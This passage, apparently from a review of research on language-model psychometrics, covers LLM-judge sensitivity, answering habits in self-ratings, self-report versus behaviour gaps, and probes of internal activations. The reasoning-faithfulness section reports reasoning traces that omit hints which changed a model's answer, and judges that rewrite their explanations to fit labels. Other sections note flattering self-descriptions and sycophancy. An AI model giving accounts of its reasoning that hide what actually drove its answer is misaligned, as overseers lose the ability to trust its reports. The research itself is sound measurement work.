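Sensitivity varied widely between judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict after 56% of the relevant edits and Llama 4 Scout after 9%. None of the seven was a leading model, so the results may understate what the best judges can do. A judge may also have changed its grade after an edit without crossing the cut-off. Even so, an average sensitivity of 0.319 casts doubt on what these judges' scores measure. If a score hardly changes with the quality it is named after, its correlations with other scores must come largely from something else.

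### What surface features can predict

Chen and colleagues argue that earlier tests didn't reveal this because many of the human and benchmark labels used to check judges can be predicted without understanding the texts. They trained simple statistical models on surface features alone: answer length, counts of things like punctuation and hedging words, and short character sequences. On four public sets of labels, these models picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

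The highest figure, 67.4%, was for human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers. In another set, RewardBench, the designers tried to stop judges from succeeding by choosing the longer answer, but choosing the shorter one was then correct 59.7% of the time.

These models work like a wording baseline, since a judge's agreement with the labels is impressive only to the extent that it exceeds theirs. They can detect some content, because a sequence of five characters can be a whole word. Modern judges still agree with the labels more often than these models do. On MT-Bench, leaving out ties, the 21 judges tested by Norman and colleagues agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time. Surface features could explain some of that agreement but not all of it.

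### An invented population

Editing a text can show whether a judge scores each criterion separately, but not whether a model that role-plays people has a latent factor behind anxiety and stress or a stored list of which traits correlate. One way to test the role-playing model is to describe a population in which the traits correlate differently.

In the earlier example, worry, tension, mood swings and poor sleep had loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on proneness to distress. An experimenter invents an island where people drink a sedative tea whenever they feel distressed, so the most distressed islanders sleep best. This changes the loading of poor sleep to −0.5. The prompt describes the tea and lists the worry and sleep scores of a few dozen islanders, which correlate at −0.40. It contains no scores for tension or mood swings. The model then receives the sleep scores of new islanders and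 rates those islanders on worry, tension and mood swings.

The experimenter should measure how far each rating moves when poor sleep rises by one standard deviation. Correlations would be useless here, because they would be close to 1 or −1, as they were when GPT-4o predicted one attitude from another. The possible explanations predict these changes, in standard deviations:

| Source of the ratings | Worry | Tension | Mood swings |
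| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual pairings, updated only for worry | −0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Usual pairings, linked through worry | −0.40 | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| Latent factor with a new loading for sleep | −0.40 | −0.35 | −0.30 |

A model relying on wording would give positive numbers throughout, since the items have the same words as before. So would a model relying on a general impression that poor sleep is a bad sign. A model using linked pairings would go from poor sleep to low worry, and then from low worry to low tension, which gives −0.40 × 0.56 = −0.22. A change of sign alone therefore doesn't establish a latent factor. The ratios are more informative, because tension should move 0.88 times as much as worry with a factor, but only 0.56 times as much with linked pairings. This comparison still works if the model's ratings are all too cautious or too extreme by the same proportion.

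A model could fail for reasons unrelated to structure. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found that when a model simulates people one at a time, their answers cluster around its default response instead of varying as a real population's would. Such a model might give every islander the same tension score. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) examines whether models can follow instructions that go against their inherent tendencies when simulating people with a set level of mathematical performance.

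To separate these problems, the experimenter could add an ordinary island with the same number of examples and ask the model directly how tension and sleep should be related on the island with the tea. If the model answers correctly but still rates poor sleepers high on tension, it has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it when rating. Current models would probably answer correctly, so the ratings are the more interesting part of the test.

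### Explaining away a high score

When something has two possible causes, evidence for one makes the other less likely. Statisticians call this explaining away. The earlier example of Ben and the building work relied on it, because a list of pairings can't take account of why a score is high.

Suppose 20 of every 100 users of a health app are highly distressed, and all 20 report poor sleep. The other 80 sleep well, but a software fault has recorded poor sleep for a tenth of all users, including 8 of these 80. If Ben has a poor-sleep score, he is one of 28 such users, 20 of whom are distressed, so the chance that he is distressed is 20/28, or 71%. If the rater then learns that the fault affected Ben, his score is no longer evidence of how he sleeps, and the estimate should return to 20%.

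A recording error makes a better test than the building work, because actually losing sleep might make Ben tense. A rater that relied on stored pairings would stay at 71%. One that relied on wording would also stay high, or go higher if the message about the fault mentioned sleep again. As a control, the experimenter could say the fault affected Dan, not Ben. Ben's score would then be genuine, and a rater that lowered its estimate anyway would be reacting to the mere mention of a fault.

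This version is weaker evidence against a general impression, because a rater could take the fault into account before forming its impression of Ben. A version for LLM judges avoids this problem. A judge reads an essay full of spelling mistakes and scores the spelling as submitted and the quality of the argument. It then scores both again after being told that the student typed on a broken keyboard. The spelling score should stay low, because the mistakes are still there. If the mistakes had lowered the argument score, that score should rise. A single impression can't produce this result, because it would raise both scores or neither.

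The same test helps to distinguish a halo effect from sensible inference. If a judge lowered the argument score because weak spellers often argue badly, it should stop doing so once it is told that the keyboard caused the mistakes. The score should stay low if the judge penalizes messy text whatever the cause.

Recent models could probably solve the puzzle about the app if someone presented it as a probability problem. The experimenter should therefore put the fault among other details in a person's file and ask for ordinary ratings, including some on dimensions unrelated to the fault. Invented causes are also better than familiar ones, since a model's training data may include many stories about people whose neighbours keep them awake.

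### Unpublished scales and populations

Real data have an advantage over invented islands because the correct answers come from people rather than from the experimenter. But a model may have been trained on published findings that include the result, as could have happened in most of the role-playing studies.

How well an unpublished study rules out recall depends on what is new about it. New answers to an old questionnaire rule out very little, because correlations tend to be similar from one sample to the next. New items about a familiar trait, such as those GPT-4 wrote for its own personality tests, rule out recall of the correlations between the items, but the model may still be recalling what it has read about the trait. The most informative cases are those where published findings would mislead the model.

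Suppose anxiety and stress usually correlate at 0.50, but researchers find a profession where the correlation is 0.20. They describe the working conditions to the model and ask it to role-play members of the profession or to predict the correlation directly. If the description gives a reason for the weaker correlation, a model that understands why anxiety and stress normally go together could predict that it would be weaker. A model that relies on wording, a general impression or recalled findings would produce a correlation too close to 0.50. Human experts should get the same description, because if they can't predict the change either, the model's failure is only weak evidence that it lacks understanding.

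If researchers measured many pairs of dimensions and picked those with the most surprising correlations, some would be surprising only by chance. To avoid this, they could recruit 800 people, use data from half of them to pick the pairs, and use data from the other half to measure the correlations. With 400 people, a correlation of 0.20 has a standard error (its typical random error) of about 0.05, so a difference of 0.30 from the published value would be easy to detect.

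Researchers should also turn off the model's web access and record its predictions before releasing any data. They should again mainly compare the model with a predictor that uses only published correlations, which would do very well on ordinary groups and badly on the chosen pairs. If the model's accuracy fell just as sharply on those pairs, recall would be the simplest explanation for its earlier success. If its predictions moved in the right direction for several unrelated groups, each with a different cause, it would be hard to argue that the model was recalling a stored list of findings.

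## Models' ratings of themselves

Researchers have no agreed list of a model's true traits to check its self-ratings against, so they have often judged the ratings by whether the answers are orderly. They give a questionnaire to many models, treat each model as one respondent, and look for factors.

A factor can appear in such answers without any trait behind it. Some models may be more likely than others to agree with any statement or to give flattering answers. A model may also recognise which trait an item measures and give matching answers to all the items about that trait.

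### How opposite statements can rise together

Suppose four models rate two statements, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point. A model's anxiety moves the two ratings one point in opposite directions, and its answering habit moves both two points in the same direction.

| | Anxiety | Habit | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
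| Model A | +1 | +2 | 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 | 4 − 1 + 2 = 5 |
| Model B | −1 | +2 | 4 − 1 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 |
| Model C | +1 | −2 | 4 + 1 − 2 = 3 | 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 |
| Model D | −1 | −2 | 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 | 4 + 1 − 2 = 3 |

The two ratings correlate at 0.60, but would correlate at −1 without the habit. The habit has a variance of 4 and anxiety has a variance of 1. Each rating's variance is the sum of these variances, 5, and the covariance is their difference, 3, so the correlation is 3/5. A positive correlation between opposite statements therefore means that respondents differ more in the habit than in the trait.

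A questionnaire containing only statements like the first would hide the problem, because its items would correlate perfectly even though the habit would account for 80% of the differences between models. Reversed items, such as the second statement, can be used to remove the habit's effect. Subtracting each "cool" rating from 8 and averaging the result with the "worry" rating gives scores of 5, 3, 5 and 3, which depend only on anxiety.

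Reversed items don't help detect socially desirable answering. A model that described itself favorably would deny worrying and agree that it stays calm, just as a calm model would.

### Reversed items in real questionnaires

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* compared 56 models with 20,993 people who had answered the same 300-item Big Five questionnaire. For each trait, the researchers correlated respondents' average rating of the ordinary items with their average rating of the reversed ones. The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. The models' correlations stayed positive when the researchers excluded five models that had given the same answer to every item.

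If such a correlation is r, the habit's share of the variation due to trait and habit combined is (1 + r)/2. In the example above, r is 0.60, so the share is 80%. By this measure, answering habits accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of those between people.

The researchers also looked at 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking, for 29 measures in all. Models' answers had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 on measures with few or no reversed items. When about half the items were reversed, the average correlation between items fell to roughly zero. The share of reversed items correlated with the consistency of answers at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. So a high alpha in this research mostly reflected how the questionnaire was written.

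The 81% to 90% figure may overstate the problem for leading models. It is a share of the differences between models, so if the models had similar traits, it would be high even with modest habits. Also, most of the 56 models were open ones with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models had weaker habits, about as strong as the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as strong for openness and extraversion. The researchers still rate them as more biased than people, comparing them with the average of all the human answers. That standard is too strict, because one person's habit of agreeing cancels another's habit of disagreeing in the average.

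On the other hand, the method counts desirable answering as part of the trait, so the remaining 10% to 19% needn't reflect real dispositions.

Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the habit isn't simply agreement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for a habit of agreeing, using questions about legal texts. In English, all five were less likely to choose "valid" or its equivalent when asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" than when asked a neutral question (is this clause valid or void?). The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

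The counts don't support Braun's conclusion that the models preferred the word "no" whether or not it meant agreement. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times when the question was neutral, so consistent answers to "Do you disagree?" would have included 2,129 replies of "no". It gave only 1,476, and the other four models also gave too few. The models seem to have rejected the suggested answer more often however the question was worded, or to have favoured the first option in the neutral version.

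### One component across 45 questionnaires

If habits affect every questionnaire, scores on unrelated subjects should rise and fall together. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, empathy, anxiety and political attitudes. Each prompt contained one item and asked for a whole number. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a principal component analysis on the scores.

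The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variation, and the second for 12.0%. Of the 45 scores, 32 had correlations stronger than 0.50 with the first component. The researchers call the first component the Pinocchio dimension, because models that scored high on it tended to agree more with statements about inner experience, such as feelings and bodily sensations.

The 47.1% is a share of the variation in these summary scores, not in the individual answers. To compute the summaries, the researchers weighted each questionnaire's items by the main pattern in the models' own answers to it, rather than using the standard trait scores. Any habit that dominated several questionnaires would therefore have appeared in the component too.

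They tested their interpretation in two ways. First, they asked the models to answer as a typical human, which reduced the variance between models by about 61%. Second, they scored each model on the items where disagreement had shrunk, giving more weight to those where it had shrunk most. These scores correlated at 0.86 with the component. But the scores and the component both use the same original answers, and the items where disagreement fell most include being persistent and caring about how one dresses, as well as mental imagery and inner speech.

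In the second, more independent test, three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, and the researchers could match 289 of the items to the component. After allowing for the other properties, items about inner life tended to correlate more positively with the component (standardised weight 0.23), while items that would make a person look good tended to correlate more negatively (−0.41). So desirable answering seems to matter at least as much as claims of inner experience. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in items' correlations with the component.

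A habit of agreeing could explain some of the rest. The items with the strongest positive correlations with the component have little in common. They include having overwhelming emotions when upset, regarding one's colleagues as friends, and seldom changing one's mind. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from one questionnaire on sensitivity to reward and punishment. Its usual scale is reversed, from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). If the researchers kept that scale, models high on the component agreed more with those statements too.

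A habit of agreeing with every statement could also produce part of the link with desirability. Most models probably reject unflattering statements, so a model with this habit would differ most from the others on those.

### Recognising what an item measures

Even a questionnaire with perfectly balanced items can produce a factor if models recognise what the items measure. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares standard items with realistic scenarios. The standard item "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" obviously hints at agreeableness. One scenario linked to agreeableness is about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

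The researchers showed seven open models an item and the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if a model finds every match and reports no false ones. Average F1 was between 0.69 and 0.83 on four standard questionnaires but 0.09, near chance, on the scenarios.

People may find the scenarios hard to recognise too. Each consists of a user's question and a possible reply. An earlier project had linked a reply to a trait if people who scored higher on the trait tended to find the reply closer to their own thinking, with a correlation of at least 0.30. A reply can meet that criterion without looking like an example of the trait.

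To test whether recognizing standard questionnaire items makes models' answers more orderly, Song and colleagues rewrote 84 of them to remove the clues. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five questionnaire, the share of variation in a model's ratings that depended on which trait the item measured fell from 49% to 24%, falling in all eight models tested. On a questionnaire about values, it fell from 53% to 43%, but only five of the eight models showed a drop.

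This is good evidence that obvious wording contributes to the order in models' Big Five answers, because the researchers changed the items and kept the models the same. But some of the effect may come from changes in meaning. The new version of "is talkative" is more extreme and less flattering, so people, too, might answer it less consistently with the other extraversion items.

Training models to follow instructions seems to strengthen the effect of recognition. In four pairs of models, the share of variation that depended on the value being measured rose from 42% without this training to 61% with it on the original values questionnaire. With the clues reduced, the share stayed at 45%. The Big Five questionnaire did not show this pattern consistently.

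### Self-ratings and behaviour

A factor that came only from answering habits shouldn't predict what a model does in other tasks. Song and colleagues measured the probability that each of eight models assigned to possible replies to users' questions, then ranked personality traits and values by the probability of the replies linked to them. Two questionnaires on the same subject gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. The questionnaires' rankings correlated with those from the replies at only 0.11 to 0.31. The probability of a reply also depends on its length and phrasing, which could hide a real disposition, although the gap between the questionnaires and the replies remained when the researchers adjusted for length.

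Questionnaires could also fail to predict models' behaviour because they ask about the wrong things. Some items involve activities that models don't do, such as going to parties, and even in people, broad traits only weakly predict specific acts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* avoids this problem with items about what models do, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The instrument's five factors are responsiveness, deference, guardedness (caution and refusing requests), boldness and verbosity, and each has an alpha of at least 0.93.

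The 25 models also wrote 2,500 replies to everyday requests. People rated 300 of the replies on the same five qualities, and three LLM judges rated all 2,500. The table shows how the models' average scores correlated.

| | Self-ratings and people | Self-ratings and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
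| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Models' self-ratings failed most clearly on guardedness, because people and LLM judges largely agreed about which models were guarded. Llama 4 Maverick's self-ratings placed it slightly below average in guardedness, but people's ratings placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

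With 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise. The correlation for verbosity could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. People's ratings were also noisy enough that even perfect self-ratings would have correlated with them at well below 1. But noise can't explain the whole gap, because correcting for it raises the correlation for verbosity to 0.71 and leaves the other four between −0.18 and 0.26.

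Models' self-ratings of responsiveness matched LLM judges' ratings much better than people's ratings. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), without a correction for testing several factors. Perhaps models share an idea of what a responsive assistant is like, and use it both to describe themselves and to judge others. If the difference holds up, agreement with an LLM judge is weak support for a model's self-rating.

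Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar gap between 25 models' self-ratings and the advice they gave. They turned questionnaire statements into dilemmas with two possible actions. All the models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. That contrast is hard to interpret, because a rating of 4 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of impulsive advice. Stronger evidence of a gap is that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice.

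Models' self-ratings can predict their behaviour when the questions are specific and asked in the same conversation as the task. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' personality scores didn't consistently predict what they did in later tasks. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more specific questions, such as whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game. They ran each of 11 models dozens of times with different settings and checked whether its answers and behaviour varied together. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 across tasks on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. Scores on the Big Five personality traits predicted almost nothing.

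When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models still answered the sycophancy questions fairly similarly in the two arrangements but behaved differently, which suggests that having the questions in the conversation had changed their behaviour. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link in separate conversations. Giving the models characters to play made their self-ratings steadier but did not restore the link.

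### Rating oneself and rating other people

These studies show that answering habits can produce orderly factors, which weakens the argument that a model must have traits because its self-ratings are consistent. The studies don't test whether a model can infer another person's traits. A model could accurately represent how anxiety and stress are related in people even if its ratings of its own anxiety were meaningless.

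The habits also affect role-played answering differently. In research on self-ratings, each model is a separate respondent, so differences between models' habits create correlations. In role-played answering, one model answers for everyone, so adding half a point to every rating doesn't change the correlations. A habit of agreeing distorts them only if it varies with the person being played, for instance if the model agrees with more statements when it plays someone agreeable.

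Recognising what an item measures may be part of doing the task well. Knowing that a new statement is about neuroticism helps to predict how a moody person will answer it, and a psychologist would use the same knowledge.

Song and colleagues found this knowledge in one kind of answer but not another. They told models to answer as members of groups defined by gender, age, politics or education, and compared the resulting changes in values with real differences between those groups in the European Social Survey. On the longer values questionnaire, the models' changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to the human differences, although the changes were more than three times as large relative to the spread of the scores. For the probabilities of replies to users, the similarity was −0.03. The models had evidently learned some of the values that go with each group, perhaps as stereotypes,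 but playing a member of the group didn't make the matching replies more probable.

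## Written reasoning and internal activations

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can also read an open model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Both give information about how a model arrives at its scores that the scores alone can't provide.

Liu and colleagues examined written reasoning in the second half of their role-playing study. Five of their 12 model versions produced a reasoning trace, a text in which the model works towards its answers. The researchers had four models read these traces and list the Big Five statements that each predicted answer had relied on. They then averaged the lists into a profile of 20 weights, one for each statement.

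They compared these profiles with the weights from two regressions. One regression predicted people's real answers from the same 20 statements, so its weights measured how informative each statement really was. The other predicted the scores that came from the wording baseline. The researchers made each comparison across the 20 statements and again across the five traits:

| Profiles compared | Correlation across statements | Correlation across traits |
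| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning traces and human data | 0.207 | 0.981 |
| Reasoning traces and wording baseline | 0.087 | 0.790 |
| Human data and wording baseline | 0.201 | 0.787 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models follow a "concept-driven" strategy, in which they identify the trait that matters for a questionnaire and reason from it, without distinguishing between the statements that measure it.

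### Five weights in each profile

The figure of 0.981 looks like strong support, but each trait profile has only five numbers. Suppose the human data and a reasoning trace give these weights, in percent, for predicting anxiety:

| | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human data | 10 | 5 | 15 | 60 | 10 |
| Reasoning trace | 15 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 5 |

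The two profiles correlate at 0.98 overall but at exactly 0 across the four traits other than neuroticism. When one weight is much larger than the rest, two profiles that agree on it will correlate very highly. Most of the nine questionnaires concern distress or ways of coping with it, so neuroticism probably dominates many of the real profiles too.

The models' reasoning therefore seems to identify the most relevant trait for each questionnaire. This is real knowledge, but a model could get it from a memorised table that pairs anxiety with neuroticism. It could also get most of it from similar wording, since the wording baseline matches the human data at 0.787.

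The low match across statements is hard to interpret for a different reason. People who have frequent mood swings also tend to get upset easily, so weight can shift from one statement to the other with little effect on the regression's predictions. In a sample of 816 people, chance may partly decide which statement gets more weight. Fitting the regression separately to two halves of the sample would show how much of the human profile is stable enough for any model to match.

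The annotators may have added to the agreement. They saw the 20 statements along with each trace, and presumably know as much psychology as the models that wrote the traces. Given a vague trace about a worried person, an annotator could fill in the neuroticism statements from its own knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that the profiles of different models correlated at 0.934, and took this as a sign that the models had independently arrived at the same strategy. Shared assumptions among the annotators would also raise that correlation. Having the annotators guess the statements without seeing a trace would be a useful control.

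### A summary written from the scores

The traces often contained a short description of the person. Liu and colleagues extracted these summaries and had five models predict the questionnaires again, using the summary, the 20 answers or both. These are the averages across the five models:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy (average correlation with real scores) | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary only | 0.381 | 1.44 |
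| 20 answers only | 0.408 | 1.50 |
| Both | 0.418 | 1.54 |

The summary alone preserved 93% of the accuracy, and adding it to the answers raised accuracy slightly. The researchers infer that the summaries contain "emergent, second-order information" about how a person's traits combine.

A summary can't add information about the person, because the model wrote it from her 20 answers and knew nothing else about her. By the data-processing inequality in information theory, no calculation on a set of data can increase the information the data contain about something else. But a summary can save work, just as multiplying 47 by 36 mentally is easier with 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282 written down, although both products follow from the original numbers.

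The gain was also small, at 0.003 for three of the five models, 0.015 for Gemini and 0.026 for DeepSeek. In all 15 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy divided by slope was between 0.26 and 0.28. The earlier calculation predicts a constant ratio if the summary only reduces irrelevant variation in a model's answers.

The summary alone may succeed for a simpler reason. Each model wrote its trace while predicting a particular questionnaire, so the summary can already contain the prediction. In the paper's example from the questionnaire on perceived risk, the summary describes someone who is "relatively pessimistic, often overestimating the probability of negative events". With that description, a model hardly needs the 20 answers to fill in a questionnaire about risk. Predicting one questionnaire from a summary written for another would be a harder and more informative test.

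### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

A summary may predict a model's answers perfectly without having played any part in producing them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets three requirements for written reasoning to faithfully describe how a model reached its answer. The reasoning is sufficient if someone could predict the answer from it. It is complete if the prompt adds no further information about the answer. It is necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

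The summaries did well on sufficiency, but a model might compute its predictions directly from the 20 numerical answers and write a fitting summary without using it. Testing whether the summary is necessary requires an intervention, such as keeping the 20 answers the same, replacing a summary of a worried person with one of a calm person, and checking whether the predictions change to match.

Jia and colleagues also show that a trace can leave out something that influenced the model's answer. They added hints to hard science questions and kept the cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. Four leading models then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B but only 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. In nearly half of the DeepSeek model's cases, therefore, no annotator could have identified the hint's influence from the text.

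Readers also find it hard to tell which parts of a trace mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each step and had the model finish each one 50 times to measure how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time made no difference, but the second time it found a sign error, and the probability of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

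Du and colleagues then asked other models to identify the important steps from the text alone. The best beat chance, but scored only a ninth to a sixth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Training models for the task helped, mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer.

The annotators in the personality study had an easier task, since listing the statements mentioned in a trace takes only careful reading. Judging whether a model relied on a statement is harder, and resembles the task that readers did badly here. But these results come mostly from small models solving maths problems, so the figures may not carry over to ratings.

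Du and colleagues ran one test that is closer to a rating task. A small model judged whether the writer of each of 100 anecdotes had been in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of its reasoning traces contained at least one step that affected the verdict. When the prompt included a cue in favour of one verdict, the model gave that verdict 95% of the time, and only 15% of the traces contained such a step.

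LLM judges have a similar problem. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare pairs of news summaries, one by a language model and one by older software. The same texts appeared with no labels, correct labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges. They report that explanations shifted substantially to fit the labels. Some of their measures cover only cases in which the verdict stayed the same, so a change of verdict can't account for the new reasons. Random variation between calls wouldn't consistently favour the label either. The problem shrank when judges had to write down evidence for each criterion before giving any scores.

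*Position* (2026) describes a test that would suit role-played answering, in which researchers change the factors that the model called decisive in its reasoning and check whether its answer changes accordingly. If a model writes that Ben's mood swings explain his predicted anxiety, the prediction should fall when researchers edit the prompt so that Ben disagrees with the statement about mood swings. It should hardly change when they edit a statement that the model called irrelevant.

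There is a reason to expect mixed results. According to earlier research cited by Du and colleagues, reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. But seven of the 12 versions in the role-playing experiment had no separate reasoning stage and also exaggerated human correlations, so the models evidently don't need much written reasoning to reproduce the human pattern.

Even perfectly faithful reasoning would not show whether a model understands how rating dimensions relate or reproduces surface correlations. A model might write that a person is high in neuroticism and that neurotic people tend to be anxious, and then answer on exactly that basis. The reasoning would accurately describe how the model reached its answer, even if the model had only looked up a memorised pairing.

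### Contrastive directions

Since written reasoning may omit or distort what influenced an answer, some researchers examine the model's internal states. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning with its internal states at successive layers. Hsu and colleagues studied internal states in models that answered questionnaires with a single number and no written reasoning.

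A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment, and the next layer takes these numbers as input. A direction is a pattern of change in those numbers, and researchers look for directions that correspond to concepts such as loneliness.

The study used 14 variants of two open model families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Each size came as a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruct model, trained further to follow instructions. The human data were the 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires on empathy, mood, peace of mind, personality, sense of self, life satisfaction and loneliness, with 16 subscales in all.

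To find a direction for loneliness, Hsu and colleagues took these steps:

1. They wrote a prompt containing answers to all 114 items. The loneliness items had the highest possible answers, and all the others had random ones.
2. The model responded as this person to 20 open questions, such as how she spends a weekend. The researchers averaged its activations over the text it wrote.
3. They did the same with the lowest possible answers to the loneliness items.
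4. After ten rounds with new random answers, they had 200 texts of each kind. They subtracted the average activations for the "low" texts from those for the "high" texts.

The result is a contrastive direction. Because the answers are random, they contain no hint that lonely people tend to be dissatisfied with life. If the loneliness direction still points away from the life satisfaction direction, the relation must come from the model.

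The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of the 16 directions and compared the resulting 120 numbers with the 120 human correlations. In the earlier example of four people, anxiety correlated with stress at 0.71 and with optimism at −0.50, and stress correlated with optimism at −0.71. If a model's directions had cosines of 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3 for the same pairs, the two lists would correlate at 0.99.

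An ordinary significance test would be misleading here because each dimension appears in several pairs. The Mantel test instead shuffles the dimension names in one of the tables. If anxiety and optimism swap names, the cosines become −0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, and the match drops to −0.81. Repeating this many times shows how often a match as good as the real one would arise by chance. Three names have only six possible orders, which is too few for a useful test, but 16 have about 21 trillion, of which Hsu and colleagues sampled 10,000.

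The match was 0.66 for the largest instruct model, Qwen 14B, 0.42 for Qwen 7B and 0.37 for Llama 8B. It was close to zero for the smaller models and no higher than 0.14 for any base model. The researchers chose the layer with the best match for each model, which somewhat inflates these figures. At a fixed depth of about 60% of the network, the match for Qwen 14B Instruct was 0.51.

Similar wording explains very little of this. When the researchers removed the part of the match predictable from item embeddings, the average across the 14 variants fell only from 0.115 to 0.113. The average is low because most variants showed almost no match to begin with, but the drop was below 0.03 in every variant, including the one that started at 0.66. Hommel and Arslan's results suggest that ordinary embeddings are a weak measure of wording, so a trained baseline might account for more. Hsu and colleagues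 also say that the control doesn't rule out broader associations that the models have learned.

According to the paper, every item of the chosen subscale got the highest answer in the "high" prompt. But each Big Five trait had just two items, one of them reversed. Taken literally, this means the highly extraverted person agreed strongly with both a statement and its opposite. The researchers may have flipped the answers to reversed items first. If they didn't, the directions for the five traits would partly reflect a tendency to agree with any statement.

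### What a probe can learn by itself

The second method examines what can be predicted from a model's activations. Hsu and colleagues gave a model a real student's answers to one questionnaire, followed by an item from another, and recorded the activations just before the model answered. They trained a ridge regression probe to predict the student's real answer from those activations, and tested it on students whose data hadn't been used in training. Finally, they calculated the correlations between the probe's predictions for different subscales.

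For Llama 8B Instruct, 78 of 96 subscale predictions were better than chance, with an average correlation of 0.29 between predicted and real scores. The table compares six of the nine models tested.

| Model | Match between directions and human correlations | Slope of probe's predictions | Slope of model's own answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3B Instruct | 0.03 | 1.38 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 0.42 | 1.65 | 1.41 |
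| Qwen 14B Instruct | 0.66 | 1.77 | 1.53 |
| Qwen 14B Base | 0.13 | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.37 | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| Llama 8B Base | −0.06 | 1.63 | 1.00 |

Across all nine models, the probe slopes ranged only from 1.38 to 1.77, while the slopes of the models' answers ranged from 0.52 to 1.53. Hsu and colleagues call the gap "readout attenuation", but they use the term only as a name for the difference between the two measurements. It is not evidence that even small models contain an exaggerated version of human psychology and fail to express it.

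The probe's regression may have learned how the dimensions relate from its training data rather than from the language model. Suppose the prompt contains a student's answers about loneliness, and the activations preserve them. The regression can learn from other students' real answers that lonely people tend to be less satisfied with life. It could then predict this student's satisfaction from the activations even if the language model encoded no relation between the two. This would also explain why the probe slopes vary so little between models of very different sizes. Researchers could check by training the same regression directly on the answers in the prompt, without the language model.

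Hsu and colleagues tested whether the activations contain information about individual students. When they shuffled which activations belonged to which student, the probe slope for Llama 8B Instruct fell from 1.70 to 0.25. But each student's answers were in the prompt, so we would expect the activations to contain some trace of them.

They also found that the probe itself inflates slopes. They tested this in their simulation with artificial scores, where they replaced the language model's activations with noisy data. The same kind of probe produced slopes of up to 1.56, although the data contained no exaggeration.

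To correct for this, the researchers estimated each model's inflated baseline and subtracted it from the observed slope. The remainder ranged from −0.09 for Qwen 3B Instruct to 0.66 for Qwen 14B Instruct, and it still correlated at 0.88 with the slope of the models' own answers. However, they had to estimate the noise from the reliability of the contrastive directions, which is a different measurement. If the probe's noise had inflated the slope for Qwen 14B as much as they assumed for Qwen 3B, the 14B model's remainder would be about 0.3.

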